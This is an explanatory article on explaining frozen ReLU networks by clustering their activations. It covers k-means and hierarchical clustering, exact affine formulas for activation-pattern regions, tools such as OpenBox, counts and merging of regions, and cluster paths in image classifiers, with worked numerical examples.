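# Explaining trained neural networks by clustering, without changing the network

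## What does it mean to explain a trained network without changing it?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Its developers set up a large calculation with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers on examples until the outputs are mostly right. The trained network is often accurate but hard to understand, because its developers didn't write the rules it follows, and nobody can tell why it produced an output by reading several million tuned numbers.

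Clustering is one way to examine a trained network without changing it. Researchers run inputs through the network, record its internal activity, and group similar records. If all the photographs with a red patch in the corner land in one group, that is a clue that the network responds to the patch. Such clues are useful because, as Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) explain in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, high accuracy may come from artefacts in the data instead of a sensible representation of the problem, and nobody can tell which from the accuracy alone.

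### Neurons, layers and activation vectors

A network is made of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For example, a neuron might have weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. On the inputs 3 and 1, its total is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so it outputs 4 and counts as on. On the inputs 1 and 4, its total is 2 − 4 − 1 = −3, so it outputs 0 and counts as off.

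An activation vector is the list of numbers that the neurons of one layer produce for one input. A layer of 80 neurons gives 80 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 80-dimensional space, so 10,000 photographs give 10,000 points to cluster. An activation pattern is a cruder record of only which ReLU neurons were on. *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network* (2021) groups inputs that share a pattern into one cluster. This is mathematically convenient because the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum plus a constant on those inputs, which form a linear region.

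Training adjusts a network's weights and biases. The network is frozen if they stay unchanged after training. Its accuracy is the share of test inputs, which are not used in training, for which its output is correct.

### Reading, imitating and altering

People use "explaining a network" for three different activities, and a virtue of one easily gets credited to another.

Reading a trained network means running it without changing its weights, recording what it computes, and analysing the record separately. In *Cluster Paths*, for example, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) pass training images through an image classifier and cluster the activation vectors at several layers. They then describe each new image by the sequence of clusters its activations fall into, such as 2 → 5 → 1.

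Clustering a trained network's activation vectors cannot change its accuracy, because accuracy depends on the network's outputs, and clustering changes neither the weights nor the inputs that produce them. Yet preserved accuracy is sometimes presented as though it were a finding. The abstract of *Cluster Paths*, for example, includes the phrase "without sacrificing accuracy" in the same sentence as two measured results. Assigning photographs to groups at random, without using the activation vectors, would also leave the accuracy unchanged. Preserved accuracy is convenient, since nobody has to retrain the network or defend a weaker model, but it is not evidence that the groups mean something.

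Imitating means training a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to give the same outputs as the network. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, did this with decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about the input. Their algorithm, TREPAN, queries the network with inputs and grows a tree to reproduce its answers. The network still doesn't change, but the object of study is now the tree, a separate model with its own accuracy. On a set of heart-disease records, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the tree 81.8%. This difference affects predictions only if the tree replaces the network, not if people just consult the tree. A clustering method can also move from reading the network to imitating it, as when Kroeger and Bindschaedler train a random forest (many decision trees that vote) to predict the network's output from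 the cluster path alone.

Altering a network means changing its architecture, training objective or weights to make the model itself easier to follow, for instance by forcing every prediction through a layer of named concepts or by pushing most of the weights to zero. These changes can reduce accuracy, so a report that accuracy did not fall is informative.

In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (April 2026) offer a criterion for built-in interpretability. The interpretable parts must lie on the computation path, so that editing them directly changes the model's output. A cluster label fails this test because changing "cluster 5" to "cluster 2" in the record leaves the prediction the same. In a network with a layer of named concepts, switching "has wings" from yes to no makes every later layer compute from the new value. The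 criterion depends heavily on the word "interpretable", since the neurons of any network lie on the path and nobody calls an ordinary network transparent for that reason. A part can also lie on the path and have the wrong label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to verify.

*Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) describes a borderline case. The method replaces the weights of the final classifying layer in a convolutional network, a standard design for images, with averages of clustered features. It is "post-hoc" because the averages come from an already trained network, but the network then uses them to compute its output, so by the survey's criterion the method alters the model. The paper reports no loss in performance, which is more informative here than it would be for a method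 that only analyzes the network, because replacing the weights could have reduced accuracy.

### How the clustering works

The usual algorithm is k-means. The user chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for k centroids (cluster averages) that make one quantity small: the sum, over all points, of the squared distance ‖x − c‖² from each point x to the centroid c of its cluster. Bertrand, Mephu Nguifo and colleagues (2025), in *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study*, break it into three steps:

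1. Choose k starting centroids.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of the points assigned to it, then go back to step 2, and stop when nothing changes.

A layer with two neurons might produce the activation vectors (0,0), (0,2), (6,0) and (6,2) for four inputs. These are the corners of a wide rectangle. We run k-means with k = 2 and start the centroids at (0,0) and (6,0). The point (0,2) is at squared distance 4 from the left centroid and 40 from the right one, so it joins the left cluster. Likewise, (6,2) joins the right cluster. The squared distances from the points to their centroids now add up to 8. The centroids then move to the averages of their clusters, (0,1) and (6,1), which puts every point at distance 1 from its centroid and lowers the total to 4. Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops with the left pair and the right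 pair as its clusters.

If the centroids start at (3,0) and (3,2) instead, the two bottom points form one cluster, since each lies at squared distance 9 from (3,0) and 13 from (3,2), and the two top points form the other. Each centroid is already at the average of its cluster, so the algorithm stops at once with a total squared distance of 36, nine times that of the other answer. Widening the rectangle increases the difference without limit, because at width w the bad total is w² while the good one stays at 4.

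The standard remedy is to run k-means from several starts and keep the run with the lowest total. It also helps to choose the starts with k-means++, which picks the first centroid at random from the data and each later one with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen. If (0,0) comes first, the other three corners have squared distances 4, 36 and 40. The only choice that leads to the bad answer, (0,2), then has a 4 in 80 chance of being picked, compared with 1 in 3 if the three corners were equally likely. Kroeger and Bindschaedler use k-means++ with ten restarts, which would almost never fail on the toy rectangle. With thousands of real activation vectors, nobody knows the best possible total, so restarts improve the odds of reaching it but don't guarantee it. Even identical starting conditions may not give identical results. Bertrand and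 colleagues got inconsistent results from the k-means in scikit-learn, a popular software library, when it ran on more than two parallel threads.

Wherever it starts, k-means returns k clusters, even if the data don't contain k groups. On the corners of a square with sides of 2, splitting left from right and splitting top from bottom both give a total squared distance of 4, and an analyst who sees only one of these splits might well find a meaning for it. The result also depends on the scale of each neuron, which is partly arbitrary. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network gives the same output on every input, because ReLU(10z) = 10 · ReLU(z). Doing this to the neuron behind the second coordinate of the rectangle changes the points to (0,0), (0,20), (6,0) and (6,20). Splitting top from bottom is now better, with a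 total of 36, compared with 400 for splitting left from right. So two networks that compute the same function can yield different clusters.

Agglomerative clustering needs neither starting centroids nor a value for k. It begins with every point as its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until one is left. The resulting tree contains a clustering for every possible k, a property that *Analysis of Ward's Method* (2019) uses. Ward's criterion chooses the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between points and their cluster averages. Merging clusters of m and n points whose averages lie a distance d apart adds d² · mn/(m + n). On the rectangle, merging the left pair adds 2, as does merging the right pair, but joining the two pairs adds 36, a jump that suggests stopping at two clusters. The procedure never undoes a merger, and cluster size can make it join clusters that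 are farther apart. In a counterexample from *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (2014), three groups lie on a line, A with 4n points and B and C with n each. Merging A with B would add 20n and merging B with C only 18n, so Ward's method joins B to C, although B lies closer to A. Results can also depend on the software, since Murtagh and Legendre (2011) found in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* that common packages implement the criterion differently.

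Hierarchical clustering of hidden neurons, the ones between input and output, goes back at least to NETtalk, a network that pronounced English text. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) averaged the activity of its 80 hidden neurons for each of 79 letter-to-sound pairings. The resulting tree separated vowels from consonants completely, and the hierarchy was much the same in three networks with entirely different weights. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) froze a network that predicted the next word in simple sentences, averaged its hidden activity for each of 29 words, and got a tree that divided into nouns and verbs. Elman also passed on Tony Plate's warning that averaging a word's activity over all its contexts could produce such groups even without any learning.

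### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a surrogate gives the same output as the network. It is easy to measure, but also easy to confuse with accuracy, the share of inputs the surrogate gets right. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease tree was right on 81.8% of test cases but agreed with its network on 94.1%. Another of their trees, for DNA sequences, was right on 87.6% of them but agreed with its network on only 85.7%. The tree was therefore right where the network was wrong on at least 1.9% of the sequences. Such corrections are welcome in a classifier, but a copy of the network should reproduce its mistakes.

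An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network uses to reach its output. Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of a text, choosing random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A cluster full of cat photographs is plausible in this sense, and asking people whether it looks like a concept measures only its plausibility. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, complain that current evaluations reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

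A surrogate that often disagrees with the network cannot be a faithful account of it. Inferring faithfulness from high fidelity requires the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg make explicit, that two models give the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This seems clearly too strong. A lookup table of the network's answers to 10,000 inputs has 100% fidelity on those inputs but explains nothing, and Barez and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. Kroeger and Bindschaedler report 90% "faithfulness" on a hair-colour recognition task, but the figure measures how often their random forest matches the network, which is fidelity.

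Direct evidence of faithfulness comes from interventions. In an ablation, the experimenter removes one component or direction from the network's activity during a run and watches the output. The weights stay as they were, and the next run is normal, so this is still a study of a frozen network. Barez and colleagues write the effect of a set of components S on an input x as

s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)),

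where f is the network, M is a score for the behaviour in question, and "replaced" means that reference values stand in for the activity of S. An explanation that assigns importance to components is faithful to the extent that its importance scores track these measured effects. If someone claims that the "red patch" cluster marks what makes a network answer "cat", then removing the direction that separates this cluster from the others should make "cat" less likely. If the answer does not budge, the claim is in trouble, though the network might also hold the same information in a second place.

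Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, rather than judge it simply faithful or unfaithful. They reason that every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. Under their approach, a clustering could explain a network's behaviour well on sharp photographs but poorly on blurred ones.

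## When is a clustering explanation exact?

Grouping inputs by activation pattern gives an exact explanation, because the network applies a single formula to all inputs with the same pattern. Anyone with the weights can compute this formula, and it reproduces the network's output on every member of the group without error. K-means gives no such guarantee, since the network may treat members of the same cluster differently. However, grouping by activation pattern may produce almost as many groups as inputs in a real network, and a correct formula can still be useless to a reader.

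### Why one pattern gives one formula

An affine function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A ReLU neuron isn't affine, because its graph bends at zero, but the graph has only two straight pieces. The neuron multiplies its total z by 1 when it is on and by 0 when it is off. Once we know which neurons are on, only multiplication and addition are left.

Take a network with two hidden layers, with weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ and bias vectors b₁, b₂ and b₃, where W₃ and b₃ belong to the output layer. For an input x, let D₁ be the matrix that has a 1 on its diagonal for each first-layer neuron that is on and a 0 everywhere else, and let D₂ do the same for the second layer. Then ReLU(z) = Dz in each layer, and the whole network is

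f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying out the brackets gives f(x) = Ax + c, where

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

c = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

D₁ and D₂ depend on x only through the activation pattern, so all inputs with the same pattern share the slope A and the bias c. Each additional layer lengthens the product and adds one bias term. In *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, Nicola Picchiotti and Marco Gori prove the general case by induction on the number of layers.

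Each linear region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. As long as the pattern stays fixed, every neuron's total is an affine function of x, so the condition for a neuron to be on or off is a linear inequality with a flat boundary. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities.

### A network with four regions

Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

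h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

With both neurons on, we can drop the ReLUs and get y = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, which simplifies to x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5. Switching a neuron off deletes its term. One input from each region is enough to check the arithmetic:

| Neurons on | Formula for y | Input (x₁, x₂) | Network's output | Formula's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
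| h₁ and h₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5 | (2, 1) | 2·2 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 2 + 3 − 1.5 = 3.5 |
| h₁ only | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5 | (1, 2) | 2·2 − 0 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 2 + 4 − 1.5 = 4.5 |
| h₂ only | −x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 | (0, −1) | 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 |
| neither | 0.5 | (−1, 1) | 0 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coefficient of x₁ in this network is 1, 2, −1 or 0, depending on the region, so a single importance score for x₁ would hide the fact that raising it sometimes lowers the output. The formulas for neighboring regions still agree at the border between them. For example, on the line x₁ = x₂, where h₂ switches, the top two rows of the table both reduce to 4x₁ − 1.5.

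K-means could easily miss these regions. The inputs (1.5, 1.45) and (1.45, 1.5) have the activation vectors (1.95, 0.05) and (1.95, 0). These vectors are so close that k-means would almost certainly put the two inputs in the same cluster, although the network applies different formulas to them. The rescaling that changed the k-means clusters of the rectangle does not change the activation patterns, because it never changes the sign of a neuron's total. It also leaves A and c unchanged.

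The formula describes exactly how the output responds to the input, but not how the network computes that output. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) proves that two networks which compute the same function around an input have the same formula there, even if their architectures differ. The formula therefore doesn't show which intermediate concepts a network uses.

### Three readable clusters and a training choice

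Picchiotti and Gori first tried the method on a task with a known answer. They generated 100,000 samples with ten yes-or-no features, and the correct output was

t = (v₁ and v₃) or (v₂ and not v₃).

The feature v₁ determines the answer when v₃ is 1, and v₂ determines it when v₃ is 0. The other seven features are noise. A network with hidden layers of four and two neurons reached 100% accuracy, and the data produced only three activation patterns in it.

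One cluster contains all the inputs that the network classifies as 0, and every hidden neuron is off for these inputs. A second contains the inputs with v₁ = v₃ = 1, and its formula has a positive coefficient for v₁ and a zero coefficient for v₂. The third contains the inputs with v₂ = 1 and v₃ = 0, and its formula has a zero coefficient for v₁ and a positive coefficient for v₂. The two clusters of inputs classified as 1 therefore correspond to the two halves of the rule.

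This is due more to the clusters than to the formulas. Every input in the cluster with v₁ = v₃ = 1 has the same value of v₁, so the positive coefficient for v₁ describes a change that never happens within the cluster. If we set v₁ to 0, the correct answer becomes 0 and the input moves to the all-off cluster, where a different formula applies. The zero coefficient for v₂ is more informative, because v₂ varies within the cluster without affecting the network's output.

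Their second experiment used records of passengers on the *Titanic*, with seven features such as age, sex, ticket class and fare. A network of the same size predicted survival with 77% accuracy, again with three clusters. The network predicts death for everyone in one cluster, which contains only third-class men (4% of all passengers), and survival for everyone in another, which contains only first-class women (16%). In the women's cluster, the coefficient for age has the opposite sign from the others, so being older raises a woman's predicted chance of survival.

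That leaves about 80% of the passengers in one mixed cluster, of whom 38% survived. The clustering doesn't distinguish between these passengers, so only the formula explains how the network's predictions for them differ. It shows that the network treats them exactly as a logistic regression would, by converting one weighted sum of the features into a probability. But readers who expect the clusters to reveal kinds of passenger will find only two, both small.

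Picchiotti and Gori trained both networks with an activity regulariser, a penalty that grows with the neurons' outputs and so favours networks in which few neurons are on. Without it, the network for the Boolean task still gave correct answers but had eight clusters, one for each combination of v₁, v₂ and v₃. These clusters form a lookup table that no longer shows the two-part rule. The readable result therefore depended on training with the penalty. They give no comparison without the penalty for the *Titanic* network.

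It is also unclear how far such penalties help elsewhere. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, tried penalising activations and large weights in networks with one to three hidden layers. The penalties made little difference in shallow networks and had inconsistent effects in deeper ones, where penalising large weights sometimes increased the number of regions. Barua et al. suggest penalising the variety of activation patterns directly.

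### OpenBox

Three years before the *Titanic* experiment, Chu, Hu and colleagues turned the same mathematics into a general tool called OpenBox (*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, 2018). OpenBox runs each training input through the frozen network and records the activation pattern. For each new pattern, it computes and stores A, c and the inequalities that bound the region. The running time grows in proportion to the number of training inputs. OpenBox works for any activation function made of a few straight pieces, of which ReLU is the simplest.

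A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns class scores into probabilities. Softmax isn't affine, so OpenBox keeps it separate from the affine part and writes the network as softmax(Ax + c). The affine part alone still determines the predicted class, because the class with the highest score also gets the highest probability.

The experiments used small greyscale pictures of clothing, with one network for ankle boots and bags and another for coats and pullovers. OpenBox matched the networks' predictions on all the sampled test images, as the algebra guarantees. LIME, a popular method that perturbs an input many times and fits a linear model to the network's responses, often gave predictions far from the network's on coats and pullovers. Chu and colleagues then blanked out the pixels with the largest coefficients under each method. The networks' predictions changed more with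 OpenBox's pixels than with LIME's, which is direct evidence that OpenBox's coefficients identify what the output depends on.

OpenBox also reports the boundaries of a region, after discarding redundant inequalities. These boundaries show why an input falls in this region and not in a neighboring one, which A and c do not. In the Boolean task above, the boundaries provided most of the explanation.

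One version of the coat-and-pullover network seems mainly to have found a better linear rule than logistic regression did. One of its regions held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and that region's formula classified 89.4% of them correctly. Chu and colleagues liken this to divide and conquer, with a few awkward images set aside so that a linear rule can handle the rest. But the formula got about 7,040 images right, so it would score at least 88% if applied to all 8,000. Logistic regression, which is also a linear rule, scored 84.7% on the same 8,000, so setting aside 126 images can't account for most of the difference.

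That region contained 3,932 coats and 3,942 pullovers, so an activation pattern doesn't generally determine the class. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, 2026) collects the patterns that occur for each class and rewrites them as polynomial equations that a pattern must satisfy to belong to the class. The equations work in the paper's small example, a network for "exactly one of two inputs is 1", where the four possible inputs give four different patterns. But equations about hidden neurons alone could not separate coats from pullovers in the same region.

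### How many regions are there?

Picchiotti and Gori name the potentially large number of clusters as a limitation of their method. In principle, N neurons have 2ᴺ patterns, but geometry excludes most of them when the network has few inputs. With n inputs and a single hidden layer of m neurons, boundaries in general position create

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. For the worked example this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. With 40 neurons and two inputs it is 1 + 40 + 780 = 821, while 2⁴⁰ is more than a trillion. Extra layers can raise the maximum exponentially, because the boundaries of later neurons bend wherever they cross those of earlier ones.

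Trained networks stay far below that maximum. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved a bound on the average number of regions in networks with random weights, as they are before training. The bound grows roughly as Nⁿ/n! for N neurons and n inputs, regardless of depth. They then trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for 60 neurons, and changed little over 20 passes through the training data.

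"Surprisingly few" is less reassuring for images, because the slices had two dimensions and an MNIST image has 784 pixels. When a network has more inputs than neurons, the theorem's bound becomes 2ᴺ, which excludes nothing. Hanin and Rolnick also point out that people often confuse the number of pattern regions with the number of distinct pieces of the function. Inputs with different patterns can get the same affine function, for instance when a whole layer is off and the output is constant. There are therefore at least as many pattern regions as pieces, although the two numbers are close for typical weights.

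The number of regions that contain data is what matters for an explanation. OpenBox found 78 of 1,024 conceivable patterns for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers, but those networks had only ten hidden neurons. Barua and colleagues trained networks on 4,601 emails to recognise spam. A single hidden layer of eight neurons gave 195 occupied regions, adding a layer of four gave 357, and three layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons gave 1,981. With three layers, the test emails fell into 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training emails. A list of clusters built from the training data would therefore have missed almost half the regions that the test emails fell into.

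On MNIST, networks that took the raw pixels as input had between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one per image. Each formula was still exact, but almost every cluster contained only one image. The count fell to between 3,227 and 6,623 when Barua and colleagues first passed the images through convolutional layers and analysed only the layers after them. But the coefficients then apply to 128 learned features, which would also need to be explained.

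Regions also have many neighbours. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) prove that a region has at most 2n neighbours on average, where n is the number of inputs, and that the average approaches this limit as the network grows. For an image of 784 pixels, the limit is 1,568. Moving to a neighbouring region switches a single neuron on or off. In their experiments, regions that contained data had more neighbours on average than empty ones. A complete explanation of why an input falls in its region may therefore involve hundreds of inequalities.

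### What merging regions costs

An obvious remedy is to merge regions with similar formulas. An analysis cited in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) gives some reason to expect this to work, since it found that many regions in trained networks were locally redundant, with similar affine functions. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, tried merging on data that included 9,871 credit records from the scoring company FICO. A network trained on 80% of these records had 7,423 occupied regions, 98.2% of which contained either a single record or only records with the same outcome.

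Their procedure has three steps:

1. Treat the coefficients and bias of each region as a point, and merge similar points by agglomerative clustering, but only where the regions lie near each other in the input space.
2. Absorb clusters with few samples, for example fewer than 30, into the nearest large cluster.
3. Fit a new linear model to the correct labels in each remaining cluster.

The last step replaces the network's formulas with models learned from the data. The following results are averages over 100 repetitions, except the region counts, which come from one trained network per dataset. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Higher AUC and lower squared error are better.

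| Dataset and measure | Regions before merging | Average clusters after merging | Network | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial wave, squared error | 64 | 10.3 | 0.0486 | 0.0721 |
| Two artificial rings, AUC | 530 | 9.4 | 0.917 | 0.872 |
| Boston house prices, squared error | 155 | 4.0 | 0.0074 | 0.0079 |
| FICO credit records, AUC | 7,423 | 1.6 | 0.800 | 0.805 |

On the credit records, the merging often left a single cluster. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that the deep network is needlessly complicated for this dataset and that a logistic regression is enough. This conclusion is useful to a bank choosing a model, but it is much weaker as an explanation of the network because it describes a model that could have been used instead.

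The same ambiguity affects Sudjianto and colleagues' case study of home loans. A network with two layers of five neurons predicted defaults, and merging reduced its 62 regions to three. The largest contains 85% of the loans, and credit score and the ratio of loan to house value matter most there. In the region of weak borrowers, where 90% defaulted, the main factor is whether the borrower is already behind on payments. The merged model had a slightly higher AUC on test loans than the network, 0.839 against 0.832, which supports using it as a replacement. However, they compare the merged model only with the true outcomes, so its fidelity to the network is unknown.

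Merging regions loses exactness even without new models. In the worked example, suppose we merge the region where both neurons are on with the region where only h₁ is on, and average their formulas. The result is 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 1.5. At the input (2, 1) this gives 4, but the network gives 3.5. The error is |x₁ − x₂|/2 everywhere in the two regions, so it is zero on their common border and grows without limit away from it. Similar coefficients keep such errors small only if the inputs are not too large.

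Some uses can tolerate the loss of exactness. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) try to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. For fully connected ReLU networks, they compare activation patterns by counting the neurons on which two patterns differ, then use hierarchical clustering to group similar patterns within each class. They record the range of every monitored value in each group, and treat a new input as suspicious if it falls outside many of these ranges. The method needs groups of inputs that the network processes in roughly the same way, but it doesn't need a formula that people can read.

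### Exact coefficients can be hard to read

Explaining the output for a single input doesn't require a catalogue of regions. The slope A is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which standard software computes quickly even for large networks. Multiplying each coefficient of A by its input value gives contributions that, together with the bias, add up to the output. At (2, 1) in the worked example, x₁ contributes 2, x₂ contributes 3 and the bias contributes −1.5, for a total of 3.5. Armenta computed this exact breakdown for ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, three image classifiers too large for clustering by pattern to be practical.

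The formula is hard to interpret because it has so many coefficients. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it has 150,528 coefficients per class, one for each input value. Even with 784 pixels, Chu and colleagues found the coefficients for coats and pullovers cluttered and hard to understand. They then trained a second network whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero. Its coefficients gave readable pictures that clearly marked the collar and breast of the coats and the shoulders of the pullovers. The constraint barely reduced test accuracy in this case, from 86.8% to 86.7%. The constrained boot-and-bag network had three occupied regions, compared with 78 in the ordinary one. As with the activity regulariser in the Boolean task, getting a readable explanation meant training a different network.

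When inputs are correlated, coefficients can be misleading as measures of importance, even with only two inputs. Suppose that in all the data for the worked example x₁ is exactly one more than x₂, and that both neurons are on. The network computes x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5. Another network might compute 3x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, and on these data the two always agree, since both equal 4x₂ − 0.5. The first formula makes x₂ look three times as important as x₁, and the second makes it look a third as important. Each formula is correct for its own network, but the networks differ only on inputs that never occur in the data. For this reason, Picchiotti and Gori warn against treating the coefficients as importance scores when inputs are highly correlated. Sudjianto and colleagues address the same problem by fitting their merged models with a penalty on large coefficients, which makes the coefficients more stable but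 moves them further from the network's own.

A formula also stops applying at the border of its region, which may be close. Barua and colleagues estimated how far each test flower in the Iris dataset, described by four standardised measurements, could move before some neuron switched. The median distance was 0.145 in a network with two hidden layers and 0.109 in one with three. In the deeper network, a move of 0.5 would have taken 93% of the flowers out of their regions. These figures are rough because, for neurons beyond the first layer, the calculation measures distance in the previous layer's activations rather than in the flower's measurements. Still, answering a question such as "what if the petal were half a standard deviation wider?" will often require a different formula from the one shown.

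An exact explanation isn't necessarily useful for other purposes either. Armenta compared the exact breakdown with ordinary activation vectors for detecting adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier fail. On the AlexNet network, five of the six detectors worked better with the activation vectors.

### Why transformers have no exact clusters

Everything above depends on the network's slopes staying constant as long as its activation pattern doesn't change. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, don't meet this condition.

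Many neural networks replace ReLU with a smooth function called GELU, defined as GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its slope changes continuously, from 0.5 at z = 0 to about 1.08 at z = 1. GELU neurons have no on and off states, so there is no group of inputs on which the network follows one affine formula. Chu and colleagues left smooth activation functions to future work, and Barua and colleagues argue that splitting such a network into exact affine pieces is impossible.

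We could replace the ones and zeros in D with the ratio of each neuron's output to its total. As Armenta explains, the result still adds up to the correct output for any activation function, but only at the input where the ratios were computed. At z = 1, the ratio for GELU is 0.84 while the slope is 1.08, so the formula gives the right value but underestimates the effect of a small change in z.

Layer normalisation is another obstacle. It subtracts the average of an activation vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation of the entries. This divisor is recalculated for each input, so the slope varies from one input to the next. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, also divides by a standard deviation, but after training it uses a stored number that is the same for every input, so the division is affine.

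The softmax is harmless at the end of a classifier but not in a transformer's attention layers. An attention layer calculates a score for each pair of words, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average vectors also calculated from the words. Even if the raw scores were used as weights, without the softmax, the output would contain products of three input-dependent terms, so replacing GELU with ReLU would not make a transformer piecewise affine. For each activation pattern, a ReLU layer inside a transformer is still affine in its inputs, but those inputs are already curved functions of the text.

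## What does clustering reveal in image classifiers?

Researchers have to look at what the members of a cluster share and then test their guess, because k-means doesn't guarantee that a network treats those members alike. Image classifiers suit this work because people can quickly see what forty photographs have in common. Some methods cluster the activation vectors of whole images at several layers and follow each image from cluster to cluster. Others cut the images into patches and look for clusters of parts, such as wheels or fur.

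### Following an image through the layers

A cluster path such as 2 → 5 → 1 lists the centroid nearest to an image's activation vector at each layer. Other researchers had clustered activation vectors layer by layer before Kroeger and Bindschaedler. Girish, Singh and Ralescu (2019), in *Unsupervised clustering based understanding of CNN*, used clustering to study what a classifier learns in its different layers. Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021), in *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, modelled each layer's activity as a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clouds of points, and estimated how often images in one cluster move on to each cluster of the next layer. They traced a car that one of their networks, which sorted small photographs into ten classes, mistook for a truck. At the third layer, the car's path could still have led to a cluster of cars, but it went to the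 trucks instead and stayed there until the output. Konforti and colleagues attribute this to the car's unusual rear, which looks like the front of a truck.

Convolutional networks keep a separate activation vector for each position in the image. Konforti and colleagues cluster these positions rather than whole images, and call the clusters visual words. To explain why a word s appears in an upper layer, they score each word t in the layer below:

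score(t) = n(t) · log[P(t beneath s) / P(t)]

Here n(t) is how many times t occurs in the area that feeds into s, and the ratio compares how common t is there with how common it is overall. Suppose "vertical stripe" fills 5% of all positions but 20% of those beneath "rope". The ratio is then 4, its logarithm is about 1.39, and ten occurrences give a score of 13.9. A word that is no more common beneath "rope" than elsewhere scores zero.

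These scores suggested why VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, misclassified a picture of a pineapple as a swing. The leading words in the top layer were vertical ropes, sand and foliage, and the ropes were linked to vertical stripes and single lines in lower layers. ResNet50, another classifier, classified the same picture correctly, and its leading words covered the pineapple itself. But the scores only measure which words occur together, which can happen without one affecting the other. Konforti and colleagues also trained the visual words on the class labels, so that word counts would predict an image's class. This favours words that look relevant to the class, whether or not the network relies on them.

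Measuring influence requires following the computation. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) divides a prediction among all the routes from input to output that pass through one neuron per layer. The relevance of a set of neurons is the sum of the shares of the routes through it. The shares of all routes add up to one, so relevance, unlike cluster numbers, can be compared between sets in different layers.

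*PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) replaced the probability model with k-means and drew the paths as a Sankey diagram, where each arrow's width shows how many images move between two clusters. In a network that classified handwritten digits with 99.25% accuracy, 97.3% of the zeros followed one of four paths. The average image on each path showed a different way of writing a zero, and all four paths led to the same cluster in the next layer. Thin arrows showed unusual cases, such as a few zeros that passed through a cluster made up mostly of sixes.

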